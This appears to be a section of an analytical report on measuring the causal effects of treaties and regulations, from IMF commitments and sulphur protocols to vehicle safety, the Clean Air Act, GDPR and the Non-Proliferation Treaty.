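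The historical evidence in the paper is more mixed. The first US–Soviet strategic arms agreement froze missile launchers roughly where they were, and world trade rules gained more automatic penalties as their demands increased. Both fit the argument. But the large nuclear cuts around the end of the Cold War look deep and had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts may be less deep than they appear, because the baseline comes from the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. They also count the Montreal Protocol as a shallow treaty, partly because of Murdoch and Sandler's work on voluntary cuts, which later data put in doubt.

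### Do treaties constrain countries or screen them?

Political scientists have argued most carefully about selection when studying a monetary rule. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as by stopping residents from buying foreign currency to pay for imports. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions than comparable non-signatories.

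In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) re-examined Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent. Someone who simply compared the two groups would attribute the whole 50-point gap to the treaty, but Simmons's own controls had already removed almost half of it.

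But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent about four years before signing. In those last four years, their behavior was statistically indistinguishable from that of existing signatories. The Fund generally urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. On this account, the treaty mainly screens for countries that already behave well and does little to constrain them afterwards.

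To separate the two, von Stein estimated three equations together: one for whether a country signs, one for whether a signatory imposes restrictions, and one for whether a non-signatory does. If countries that are more likely to sign than the equations predict are also less likely to restrict payments than predicted, a hidden cause such as commitment to open markets is probably driving both. The correlation between these unexplained differences was −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, though the second could have been due to chance. After allowing for this correlation, von Stein found that signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions in the first year after it had lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. By this estimate, selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect that the standard method found.

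Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, only governments that intend to keep it will sign, and the same consequences will deter them from breaking it when a crisis tempts them later. Simmons and Hopkins add that a treaty may also cause reforms made before signing, since a government may change its policies because it intends to sign. Von Stein had considered this and thought it unlikely, because countries complied better in the year they signed than in later years, and a government protecting its reputation would be expected to keep complying.

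Their statistical criticisms are serious. One variable in von Stein's signing equation marked the years after signing, so it predicted signatory status perfectly. A model of this type has no valid solution when that happens. Von Stein also changed several things at once, including how the model handled time. When Simmons and Hopkins removed only the correction for hidden selection from von Stein's model, the estimated effect for countries that had imposed restrictions within the past year rose from 9.8 to 13.7 points, so most of the drop from Simmons's 27 came from other modelling choices.

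They preferred *matching*, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that resembles it on measured traits. They had 66 signatories and 1,634 six-year stretches of non-signatory history to compare them with, but most of these stretches made poor comparisons because their estimated chance of signing averaged 2 percent, against 43 percent for the signatories. Between 42 and 47 signatories found a match, depending on how the researchers filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

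That interval includes both von Stein's 13 and Simmons's 27, so the result can't settle the dispute. Matching also adjusts only for measured traits. Simmons and Hopkins used membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital as signs of political will, which is sensible but imperfect.

Another difficulty is that the Fund generally didn't let countries sign while they still had restrictions, so a new signatory had usually just removed them, while its matched partner had faced no such condition. The treaty caused that change if the government lifted its restrictions in order to qualify, but not if it lifted them for its own reasons and signed because it now qualified. The data would look the same in either case in the year of signing, and probably in the year after. The treaty probably constrained some countries for a while, but the data are compatible with an effect of anything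 from a few points to about as much as Simmons first reported.

### The Helsinki sulphur protocol

The 1985 Helsinki protocol required its members to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. It is a good test case because many European countries stayed out and researchers have studied it with several methods.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) identifies voluntary participation as a main obstacle to evaluating the protocol. *Do collective actions clear common air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011) uses difference-in-differences to compare countries that ratified with those that didn't, in a sample of 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. The early studies found that the protocol had no effect on sulphur emissions.

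Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, reached a different answer with synthetic controls. Ratifying countries' emissions were on average 22 percent lower than those of their synthetic counterparts. Isaksen changed methods because members and non-members had not been on parallel trends. The published version of the paper uses global emissions data going back to 1970, which allows controls from outside Europe.

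Europe's non-members were not really untreated. Britain stayed out of the protocol but had to cut sulphur from its power stations under a 1988 European Community directive. If many of the control countries are cutting emissions for related reasons, difference-in-differences will show little effect even if the protocol had one.

The expert estimates that Helm and Sprinz collected imply emissions of 51 with the agreement and 59 without it (1980 = 100), a reduction of about 14 percent. This can be roughly compared with zero from the early studies and 22 percent from the synthetic controls. The estimates cover different countries and years, but they don't differ only because of noise, since each method assumes something different about what members would have emitted without the agreement.

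Even the largest estimate supports part of the argument about easy promises. If actual emissions of 51 were 22 percent below the baseline, the baseline was about 65, a cut of 35 percent. Members would then have beaten the 30 percent target without the protocol. The protocol had no depth as Downs and colleagues define it, yet it seems to have reduced emissions by a further 14 points.

One explanation is that the protocol worked in ways other than its legal requirement, for example by publicising who was polluting whom. Another is that the estimate still reflects some selection. West Germany ordered its large power plants to control sulphur in 1983, two years before the protocol, but much of the equipment came into use after it. A synthetic control that matches emissions up to 1985 would attribute much of the resulting fall in emissions to the protocol. This selection probably explains a good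 part of the 22 percent, so the true effect seems likely to be positive but smaller.

### The Convention on the Rights of the Child

*Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (Reinbold, 2019) applies synthetic controls to a treaty that every United Nations member except the United States has joined. The convention took effect in 1990 and requires governments, among other things, to reduce child mortality and develop preventive health care.

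Nearly every country has joined, leaving too few permanent outsiders for a useful comparison, so Reinbold compared countries that joined early with those that joined later. The treated group was less developed countries that joined in 1990, and the controls came from less developed countries that joined in 1993 or later. After dropping countries with missing data, Reinbold had 43 treated countries and 21 possible controls for mortality, and 41 and 18 for vaccination. The early joiners were poorer and less healthy. In the late 1980s, about 128 of every 1,000 children in the early joiners died before age five, compared with 86 in the control group, and 51 percent of infants received the full course of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, compared with 69 percent in the control group.

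The method compared each early joiner with a mix of late joiners with similar population, income, foreign aid, democracy and past health outcomes. Over the first three years, vaccination rates rose by about 4 to 5 percentage points more in the early joiners than in the mixes. Infant and under-five deaths fell by an extra 1 or 2 per 1,000 births, but that difference could easily have been chance.

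Reinbold also tried the methods that earlier studies of human rights treaties had used, and none gave consistent, significant results. Simple matching, which pairs each country with a single partner, suggested that joining raised infant mortality by 10.5 deaths per 1,000 births in the first year, and that the increase stayed within about 0.2 of that figure for seven more years. A treaty's effect would not appear in full at once and then stay constant, so the gap almost certainly existed beforehand, meaning that the method had paired less healthy countries with healthier ones. In the analysis of the tuberculosis vaccine, it matched 25 of 42 countries to Turkey.

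The synthetic controls are better but still open to doubt. They matched countries on their average vaccination rates for 1985 to 1989, and UNICEF, the UN children's fund, had begun a worldwide immunisation campaign in 1985. A country that climbed from 30 to 70 percent in those years has the same average as one that stayed at 50, but very different prospects in 1990. The early joiners started lower, so they had more room to improve and may have been rising faster. The late joiners also included Iraq, which faced war and severe sanctions just after 1990. Only eight of the 40 vaccination estimates that Reinbold reports (five vaccines over eight years) are significant at the usual 5 percent level, though that is more than the two or so expected by chance. A modest effect on vaccination is plausible, but the figure of 4 to 5 points is probably nearer the top of the range than the middle.

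### What 224 evaluations found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to combine such studies. In an account for Democracy Without Borders, an organisation that promotes global democracy, Hoffman describes searching 11 databases and 24,096 records over ten years. The team found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones in a *meta-analysis*.

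Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman add that two of the largest benefits among studies of social and civil liberties came from a trade treaty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries.

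Outside trade and finance, the researchers compared treaties with and without four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed potential to make treaties more effective. Effects tended to be smaller when more countries negotiated the treaty, and larger when studies measured them from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiation itself changes behaviour through social pressure. But von Stein's work suggests another explanation for the same pattern, that governments sign when they have just reformed.

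One limit of the method is that an average over very different treaties can hide effects in both directions. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), the plan for the review, says that the team would be "liberal" about combining different populations, treaties and outcomes, and would use further analysis to explain the variation. In Reinbold's survey of earlier research, studies of the treaty on discrimination against women generally found benefits, those of the treaty on civil and political rights found no effect, and those of the torture convention found harm, so "human rights treaties have no effect" is a poor summary of that record.

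To compare outcomes in different units, the team also converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. An effect of 5 with a standard error of 5 gives a Z of 1. Four times as much data usually reduces the standard error to about 2.5, so the same effect gives a Z of 2. A pooled Z therefore reflects both the size of an effect and the amount of evidence for it. In a field with sparse data, treaties may have effects that the analysis could not detect.

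Most importantly, pooling doesn't remove selection from the original studies. The Article VIII dispute, for example, concerns a treaty in finance, the one field where the results were consistently good. The enforcement finding also has a selection problem. Governments that expect to break a treaty have more reason to avoid one with sanctions, so enforceable treaties may attract more committed members and look more effective even if nobody imposes a sanction. According to Downs and colleagues, enforcement also tends to accompany deeper commitments, so its apparent benefit may partly reflect depth. The finding agrees with their theory and is better evidence than anyone had before, but it is a correlation among treaties whose designers chose their features deliberately.

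Findings on individual treaties can also be unreliable. Poirier and Hoffman name the Convention on the Rights of the Child as the treaty associated with the most harm, including more child labour, and report no improvement in health. Reinbold found better vaccination rates, and knew of only one earlier study that isolated the convention's effect on any outcome. Reinbold noted that child labour data from before the 1990s are so patchy that the earlier study had to fill in many of the numbers. Poirier and Hoffman themselves call for better and broader evidence.

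### Global rules and harms that have not happened

If a rule binds everyone from the same day, difference-in-differences and synthetic controls have no untreated group for comparison. A few holdouts don't help much. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the few outside it include countries that wanted nuclear weapons, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what the members would have done without the treaty.

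Both methods work again if countries join at different times, as with the children's convention, but only until the late joiners catch up. They can also work if a rule affects some places more than others. International limits on sulphur in ship fuel apply at every major American port, but people inland breathe less of the exhaust. Relative to counties further away, sulphur dioxide pollution in counties within 50 kilometres of major ports fell by about 24 percent, and deaths among people aged 45 and over fell by 2.4 percent. This kind of comparison misses any benefit that reaches more and less exposed places equally.

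An interrupted time series can estimate the effect of a global rule that starts on a single day if there is a long, fairly steady record from before it. Records of AI companies' safety practices cover only a few years, during which the models, the companies and public expectations have all changed quickly. A trend fitted to these records would be a weak baseline. Lawmakers could make later evaluation easier by applying a rule to different groups of companies on different dates, preferably assigning the dates for reasons unrelated to how careful the companies are.

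None of the three methods can estimate a rule's effect on a harm that has never happened. If neither group has had a catastrophe before or after the rule, the estimate is $(0-0)-(0-0)=0$ whether the rule is useless or essential. The methods can still estimate the rule's effect on an intermediate outcome, but not how that outcome affects the chance of the harm.

Reinbold's study shows how much an estimate can depend on that link, even when doctors understand it well. Combining the extra vaccinations with what researchers know about each disease gave an estimate of roughly 175,000 fewer deaths a year, but directly comparing death rates could not confirm any reduction.

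## How much safety and environmental rules changed outcomes

There is better data on domestic safety rules than on treaties, because governments count the deaths on their own roads and can find out which cars had air bags. The rules' estimated effects are also much larger, but most of the largest estimates come from the agencies that wrote the rules, and each depends on a debatable baseline.

### Lives saved by safer cars

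Between 1960 and 2012, deaths of people in American cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent per mile travelled. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Kahane (2015) estimated that seat belts, air bags and other vehicle technologies saved 613,501 lives over those years.

Kahane starts from the people who actually died and removes the technologies from their cars one at a time, newest first. Take 381 drivers who died in frontal crashes while wearing belts, in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Earlier NHTSA evaluations found that air bags cut the risk of death in such crashes by 25.3 percent, belts by 42 percent and the steering columns by 12.1 percent. Without any of them, the number of deaths would have been

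$$\frac{381}{(1-0.253)(1-0.42)(1-0.121)} \approx 1{,}000$$

so the three technologies saved about 619 drivers. The percentages come mostly from comparing cars built just before and just after a model gained each device. That is a better control group than most treaties offer, since the people who buy a model change little from one year to the next.

Technology accounts for only part of the 81 percent drop in risk. By 2012, technology alone would have cut the risk to 44 percent of its earlier level, and everything else (safer roads, better emergency medicine, fewer young drivers, less drunk driving) would have cut it to 43 percent. Multiplying the two gives the 19 percent that remained.

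Kahane's baseline is a world without the safety technologies, so his total may include lives that they would have saved even without the rules. The first federal standards took effect on January 1, 1968, but manufacturers had been improving door locks throughout the 1960s. Better locks account for 42,135 of the lives saved. Redesigned instrument panels, which no standard specifically required, account for part of another 34,477. Air bags that protect people in rollovers had saved 178 lives by 2012, before the standard for them began to apply to new cars. If the rules caused none of these savings, about 537,000 lives saved remain. But Congress authorised federal standards in 1966, and manufacturers introduced many effective devices between 1965 and 1967, so they may have fitted some of them "voluntarily" because they expected the standards.

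Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, more than half the total, but requiring belts in cars achieves nothing if people don't wear them. Millions of Americans left their belts unbuckled until states began requiring their use in the mid-1980s. Estimated lives saved per year then rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, and the share of potential deaths that technology prevented rose from 13.6 to 24.7 percent. At the pace of the early 1980s, that share would have reached only about 16 percent by 1988, which implies that some 4,000 more people would have died that year. If the gap of nearly nine points had lasted until 2012, it would add up to about 110,000 lives.

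This is a rough interrupted time series, and it counts the effect of concurrent publicity campaigns as an effect of the laws. It also assumes that people wouldn't have started wearing belts later without the laws. Still, a sudden jump in belt use in cars that already had belts is better evidence that a rule had an effect than the gradual spread of a device. Rules probably account for well over 110,000 but well under 537,000 of Kahane's total. The lower figure is too low because federal standards also put devices into cars whose makers would have left them out.

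Kahane also concedes that the objection to the ozone baselines applies here. Without the technologies, deaths would have climbed towards 61,000 a year instead of staying near 32,000, and the public might have responded by demanding stricter licensing or lower speed limits.

### Do drivers use up the gains?

Kahane's calculation holds driving behaviour fixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued that behaviour changes, because a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) reported evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" since safety regulation began. The economics website Econlib recounts a stronger, better-known version of the claim, in which Peltzman found that the safety features mandated in the 1960s hadn't reduced deaths at all, because more deaths among pedestrians and others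 outside cars offset the fall in deaths inside them.

Deaths equal the number of crashes times the chance of dying in one. A safety device that lowers that chance by 20 percent does not reduce deaths if crashes rise by 25 percent, since $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$. Even a smaller rise in crashes leaves pedestrians worse off, because the device protects only the people in the car.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted this result with several studies in which belts and safer designs substantially reduced occupant deaths. Peltzman had used trends in published death totals. In Kahane's later figures, safety technology was preventing only about 5 percent of potential occupant deaths in 1972, when many cars on the road were older than the standards. Actual occupant deaths fell by a fifth between 1973 and 1974 alone, around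 the time of an energy crisis and a new national speed limit. These figures suggest that death totals varied too much for other reasons to show clearly whether safety technology was having a 5 percent effect.

Later economists mostly found some offsetting behaviour but disagreed about how much. Crandall and Graham (*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, 1984) concluded that the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" the behavioural response. Garbacz (*A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no sign of offsetting. Chirinko and Harper (*Buckle up or slow down?*, 1993) found enough offsetting to leave new safety measures with only a modest net benefit, though their estimates were imprecise. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) observed that most tests had found offsetting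 but had relied on aggregate data, which can't show whether the drivers who got the safer cars were the ones who changed how they drove.

The clearest support for Peltzman comes from Formula One racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that the sport's safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. This result may not apply to ordinary drivers, because a racing driver wins by using added safety to go faster, while a commuter saves a few minutes at most.

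Complete offsetting also fits badly with the long-run record. Vehicle risk fell to 44 percent of its earlier level, so cancelling the gain would have required about 2.3 times as many potentially fatal crashes per mile. Roads, medicine and demography would then have had to produce the whole 81 percent fall alone. Partial offsetting is much more plausible. As a hypothetical example, if drivers had offset a quarter of the gain, Kahane's total would fall to about 460,000 lives.

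### The Clean Air Act

*The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990*, published by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1997, estimated the Act's benefits over those two decades at $22.2 trillion in 1990 dollars, with a range from $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion. Direct costs were $523 billion, so the central estimate of benefits is 42 times the costs. According to EPA's summary of the work, the *Retrospective Study*, an additional 205,000 Americans would have died prematurely by 1990 without the pollution controls.

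The agency reached these figures through a chain of models. It first estimated how the economy would have developed without the costs of compliance, then how much pollution that economy would have emitted and how dirty the air would have been. It used research on pollution and health to estimate how many deaths and illnesses the dirtier air would have caused, and gave many of these a value in dollars. Sulphur dioxide from power plants was 40 percent lower in 1990 than in the no-control case, carbon monoxide was 50 percent lower, and lead emissions had nearly disappeared.

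One weakness is that the EPA treated correlations between pollution and illness as causal. Its cost estimate also leaves out any harm to investment and innovation, and its benefit estimate leaves out the value of preventing damage to ecosystems and health effects from toxic air pollutants.

The main objection is that the baseline freezes pollution controls at their 1970 levels. As incomes and public concern about the environment rose over the next twenty years, some states would surely have tightened their own rules, and some factories would have replaced dirty equipment anyway. The estimate includes all of the resulting pollution cuts in the federal Act's effect. Some states might instead have relaxed their rules to attract industry, but this seems the smaller risk.

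Suppose half the clean-up would have happened without the Act. The benefits due to the Act then fall to $11.1 trillion and the costs to about $260 billion, because companies would have paid for that half anyway. The ratio of benefits to costs is still 42 to 1, but the net benefit falls from $21.7 trillion to $10.8 trillion. A wrong assumption about what would have happened without a law can therefore double its apparent contribution without changing the ratio its supporters quote.

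We can be much more confident that the Act's benefits exceeded its costs than about the size of the difference. Even if the full $523 billion in costs is attributed to the Act, it would have broken even by causing 2.4 percent of the benefits in the central estimate, or 9 percent of those in the lowest. Its share would fall below that only under an extreme assumption about what would have happened without it.

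The agency's later studies forecast, rather than measure, the effects of the amendments that Congress passed in 1990. The first, EPA's *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1990 to 2010*, again uses a baseline with no new controls beyond those in place when the amendments passed. The second, issued in 2011, projected benefits of almost $2 trillion and costs of $65 billion for 2020, according to EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act*. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, cites its projection that the amendments would prevent more than 230,000 early deaths that year.

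### The 1962 drug amendments

A rule can also do harm by keeping useful products from existing, and that harm is harder to count than road deaths. In 1962 Congress amended the drug law to require makers to get the Food and Drug Administration's approval for their claims that a new drug worked before selling it. The agency could already demand evidence of safety, and had used that power to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. The effect of the amendments should therefore be measured against a market with safety review, where doctors and patients find out for themselves which drugs work.

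Peltzman evaluated the amendments in a 1973 study, two years before his study of cars. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, he argued that the harm from delaying new drugs exceeded any benefit by orders of magnitude. A harmful drug that reaches the market causes a public scandal, but no record of the rule's effects includes the patients who die while a useful drug awaits approval.

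New drugs arrived much more slowly after 1962, but the slowdown had other possible causes. The discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s may have used up the easier opportunities, and thalidomide made companies and doctors everywhere more cautious. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which didn't adopt the same rule at the same time, and found that the productivity of drug research fell in both countries, but more steeply in the United States. This suggests that the 1962 amendments reduced research productivity, but by less than a simple before-and-after comparison would indicate.

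Counting new drugs also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a slightly altered sedative. If the amendments mostly kept out drugs that didn't work, the fall in numbers overstates the loss to patients. Peltzman seems right that the amendments harmed patients who had no good treatment, but "orders of magnitude" is hard to support with these data.

### Apps and the European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how firms use personal information, took effect on May 25, 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps on offer fell by about a third. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. The rate of new app releases fell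 by 47.2 percent.

The apps that left were a small loss, since they had only about 3 percent of the market. The case for serious harm depends on the apps that developers never launched. Use of the smaller post-GDPR cohorts, relative to the size of the market, fell by 45.3 percent, almost as much as the number of apps in them, as one would expect if the law had prevented successful and unsuccessful apps alike. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, higher costs would have deterred only the unsuccessful ones, and use would have fallen much less.

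To put a value on the loss, Janßen and colleagues estimated how readily users switch between apps. Their measure of substitution, $\sigma$, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that apps are perfect substitutes, and their estimate was 0.36. If apps disappear at random, the value of the remaining selection shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of apps raised to the power $1-\sigma$:

$$(1-0.472)^{1-0.36} \approx 0.66$$

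Halving the number of apps therefore reduces the benefit users get from the market by about a third, or 32 percent in the full model. These estimates leave out the value of better privacy, but the measured privacy gains were small. The share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions fell by 6.5 percentage points, or 2.3 after allowing for a trend already under way.

The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers left the store, compared with 37.7 to 50 percent of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues infer that the law affected developers worldwide, since it covers any firm that handles Europeans' data. But losses would also be similar inside and outside the EU if the law had caused none of them.

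Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed to Google's own policies as another cause of the drop in apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps must meet newer technical requirements, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. There was no similar drop in Apple's store, where outdated apps had never accumulated in the same way. The scholarly version of this argument is titled *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps? Nearly Impossible to Study without Platform Data* (2022).

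Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies and judged that they came too early or too late to matter, but they did not discuss the clean-up. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter, and the apps that left had received few updates. Janßen and colleagues cite both facts as evidence of the law's effect, but the facts also fit the clean-up, which targeted exactly those apps. Still, one in seven of the 650 German developers they surveyed said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, so its effect on exits isn't zero.

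The fall in new apps is better evidence, because it also happened on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't explain it. But the decline began before the law took effect, perhaps because developers anticipated the law or because the market was filling up. The halving in the number of new apps is therefore probably an upper estimate of the law's effect.

Kesler encountered the same problem in a later study of an Apple privacy policy. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, about 44 percent of the apps in the study's panel had left the store by March 2025. The steepest losses coincided with Apple's own removal of inactive apps.

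### Predicted and realised effects

The loss of apps was an unintended effect of the data protection law, and legislators often fail to foresee what a law will do. The US National Environmental Policy Act is the standard example. Its drafters saw it mainly as a statement of principles, and Congress added the requirement for environmental impact statements late, with hardly any discussion. Those statements can now take years and run to over a thousand pages, and opponents of a project can delay it by suing over gaps in them. Similarly, a provision of a 1978 tax law created the 401(k) retirement account almost by accident. Officials expected a "negligible" effect on revenue, but by 2014 the provision was costing the government $61.4 billion a year.

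Other laws have less effect than intended. A pro-housing group, which had reason to want the laws to work, found that several recent California laws to increase home building had "limited to no impact" on supply.

Memorable cases don't show how common such surprises are, so *How Predictable Are Laws?*, an article in the building and infrastructure newsletter Construction Physics, examined a random sample of 239 US federal laws from 1976 to 2023. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, researched what people expected of each law and what followed, then scored the gap from −10 (far less effect than expected) to +10 (far more). About 40 percent of the laws scored between −1 and 1. Only about 11 percent scored 5 or more in either direction, the article's threshold for a substantial divergence.

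The newsletter's author calls the results preliminary and found effects that the model had missed. A more serious problem is that the score compares the outcome with a prediction, not with what would have happened without the law. If officials predict that a law will cut a disease by 20 percent, and a new vaccine does so instead, the law scores zero, meaning it performed as predicted, even though it had no effect. The score can also understate failure. A 1988 law set a national goal of making indoor air as free of radon, a radioactive gas, as outdoor air. Exposure didn't improve, yet the law scored only −2 because the model judged that nobody had expected to meet the goal. The 11 percent figure is probably a reasonable estimate of how often federal laws greatly surprise people, but a poor estimate of how often they work.

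### The estimates compared

The rows below measure different things over different periods, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable with each other.

| Case | Outcome | Estimated effect | Baseline | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety technologies, 1960–2012 | Road deaths | 613,501 lives saved (Kahane) | Same driving, 1950s-level safety | Counts voluntary fitting; ignores riskier driving |
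| State seat belt laws, 1988 | Road deaths | About 4,000 lives saved that year (calculated from Kahane's figures) | Trend of the early 1980s continues | Publicity campaigns ran at the same time |
| Clean Air Act, 1970–1990 | Health, crops and visibility | $22.2 trillion in benefits, $523 billion in costs (EPA) | Controls frozen at 1970 levels | States and firms would have cut pollution anyway |
| 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, in 2020 | Mainly health | Almost $2 trillion in benefits, $65 billion in costs (EPA) | Controls frozen at 1990 levels | A forecast, with thirty years of frozen policy |
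| 1962 drug amendments | New drugs | Costs far above benefits (Peltzman) | Safety review without proof that drugs work | Drug research slowed in Britain too |
| GDPR, existing apps | Apps leaving Google's store | About a third of apps (Janßen and colleagues) | Exit rate before the law | Google was removing outdated apps |
| GDPR, new apps | Apps entering Google's store | 47.2 percent fewer (Janßen and colleagues) | Entry rate before the law | No untreated region; decline began early |

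## Cases in which a dangerous technology was held back

Seat belt laws and pollution limits reduce the harm from driving and burning fuel without stopping either. Some governance is more ambitious and aims to keep a technology from spreading or from being built at all. When it seems to succeed, it is hard to tell whether governance was the cause, because a technology can be absent for many reasons. A country without nuclear weapons may be obeying a treaty, but it may also lack the money, rely on an ally's weapons or never have wanted any.

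The most convincing case would be one where somebody could build the technology, wanted to, and stopped when the rule took effect. Few of the cases below meet all three conditions.

### Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. President Kennedy told a news conference that month that there might be "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear nations in the 1970s. The think tank CSIS quotes his warning in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* and asks why it didn't come true. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

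People usually credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, with limiting the number of nuclear powers. Its members, apart from the five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, promise not to acquire one and open their nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If Kennedy's range were what would have happened without the treaty, the world would have between 6 and 16 fewer nuclear powers because of it.

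Kennedy's warning is a poor baseline, though. He was describing a possibility, and he had a reason to pick a high number because he was trying to build support for a ban on nuclear tests. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes him as fearing ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful".

Kennedy's 1963 forecast of ten nuclear powers by 1970 had already failed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty could bind any country. When the treaty took effect in 1970, only China had joined the four existing nuclear powers since the forecast, making five, or six if Israel had built its first weapons by then, as most experts believe. Some governments may have held back because they expected the treaty. A partial test ban also took effect in 1963, but it allowed underground tests, and neither France nor China signed it. The simplest explanation is that Kennedy's number was too high from the start.

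### What membership of the treaty changed

Political scientists disagree about whether the NPT constrains its members or only attracts states that were already unlikely to seek nuclear weapons. Von Stein and Simmons had a similar disagreement about the monetary treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 quantitative studies of the question. Six found that members were less likely to seek or get nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

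*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most careful attempt to estimate the effect of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. They treated each country in each year as one observation and estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty, given its measured characteristics. They then matched members' observations with similar ones from non-members and ran a regression on the matched sample. The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

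That is nearly a sixfold difference, but governments that want a bomb try to hide it, so the matching may have missed real differences in ambition. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that governments with secret nuclear ambitions pursue weapons in 20 percent of years and all others never do, and that the treaty has no effect on anybody. If a third of the non-members have such ambitions but only 5.7 percent of the members do, then

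$$0.333 \times 0.20 \approx 0.067 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.057 \times 0.20 \approx 0.011$$

which reproduces the result almost exactly. Is a hidden gap that large plausible among countries that otherwise look alike? Fuhrmann and Lupu's own sensitivity tests suggest that the bias would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, and CSIS treats the study as strong evidence on that condition. But a smaller bias could still shrink the effect a lot without reversing it. If 15 percent of the non-members had such ambitions, for example, their rate would be 3 percent with no help from the treaty, and more than a third of the measured gap would be selection.

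The percentages also can't apply to every member. Applying the two rates to the treaty's roughly 185 members without nuclear weapons gives about 12 countries pursuing them in an average year without the treaty, and 2 with it. Twelve is hard to believe, since most of the 185 couldn't build a bomb. If the rates apply to only 40 capable countries (an assumed figure, though there are certainly dozens), the expected number is 2.7 a year without the treaty and 0.5 with it.

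The data are also limited. Few countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when secret programmes started and stopped, so recoding a handful of cases can change a study's findings. CSIS suspects that the treaty's causal effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", which in econometrics means that no analysis of the available data can settle it.

Case histories give limited evidence of how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained its members. Libya, Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea all pursued covert nuclear activities while they were members, so the treaty clearly did not attract only countries without nuclear ambitions. It also constrained some later governments. A leader who inherits membership and wants a bomb must either expel the inspectors, which alerts every hostile power, or hide the work from them. North Korea left the treaty three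 years before its first nuclear test in 2006, and no country has built a weapon while it was a member under inspection.

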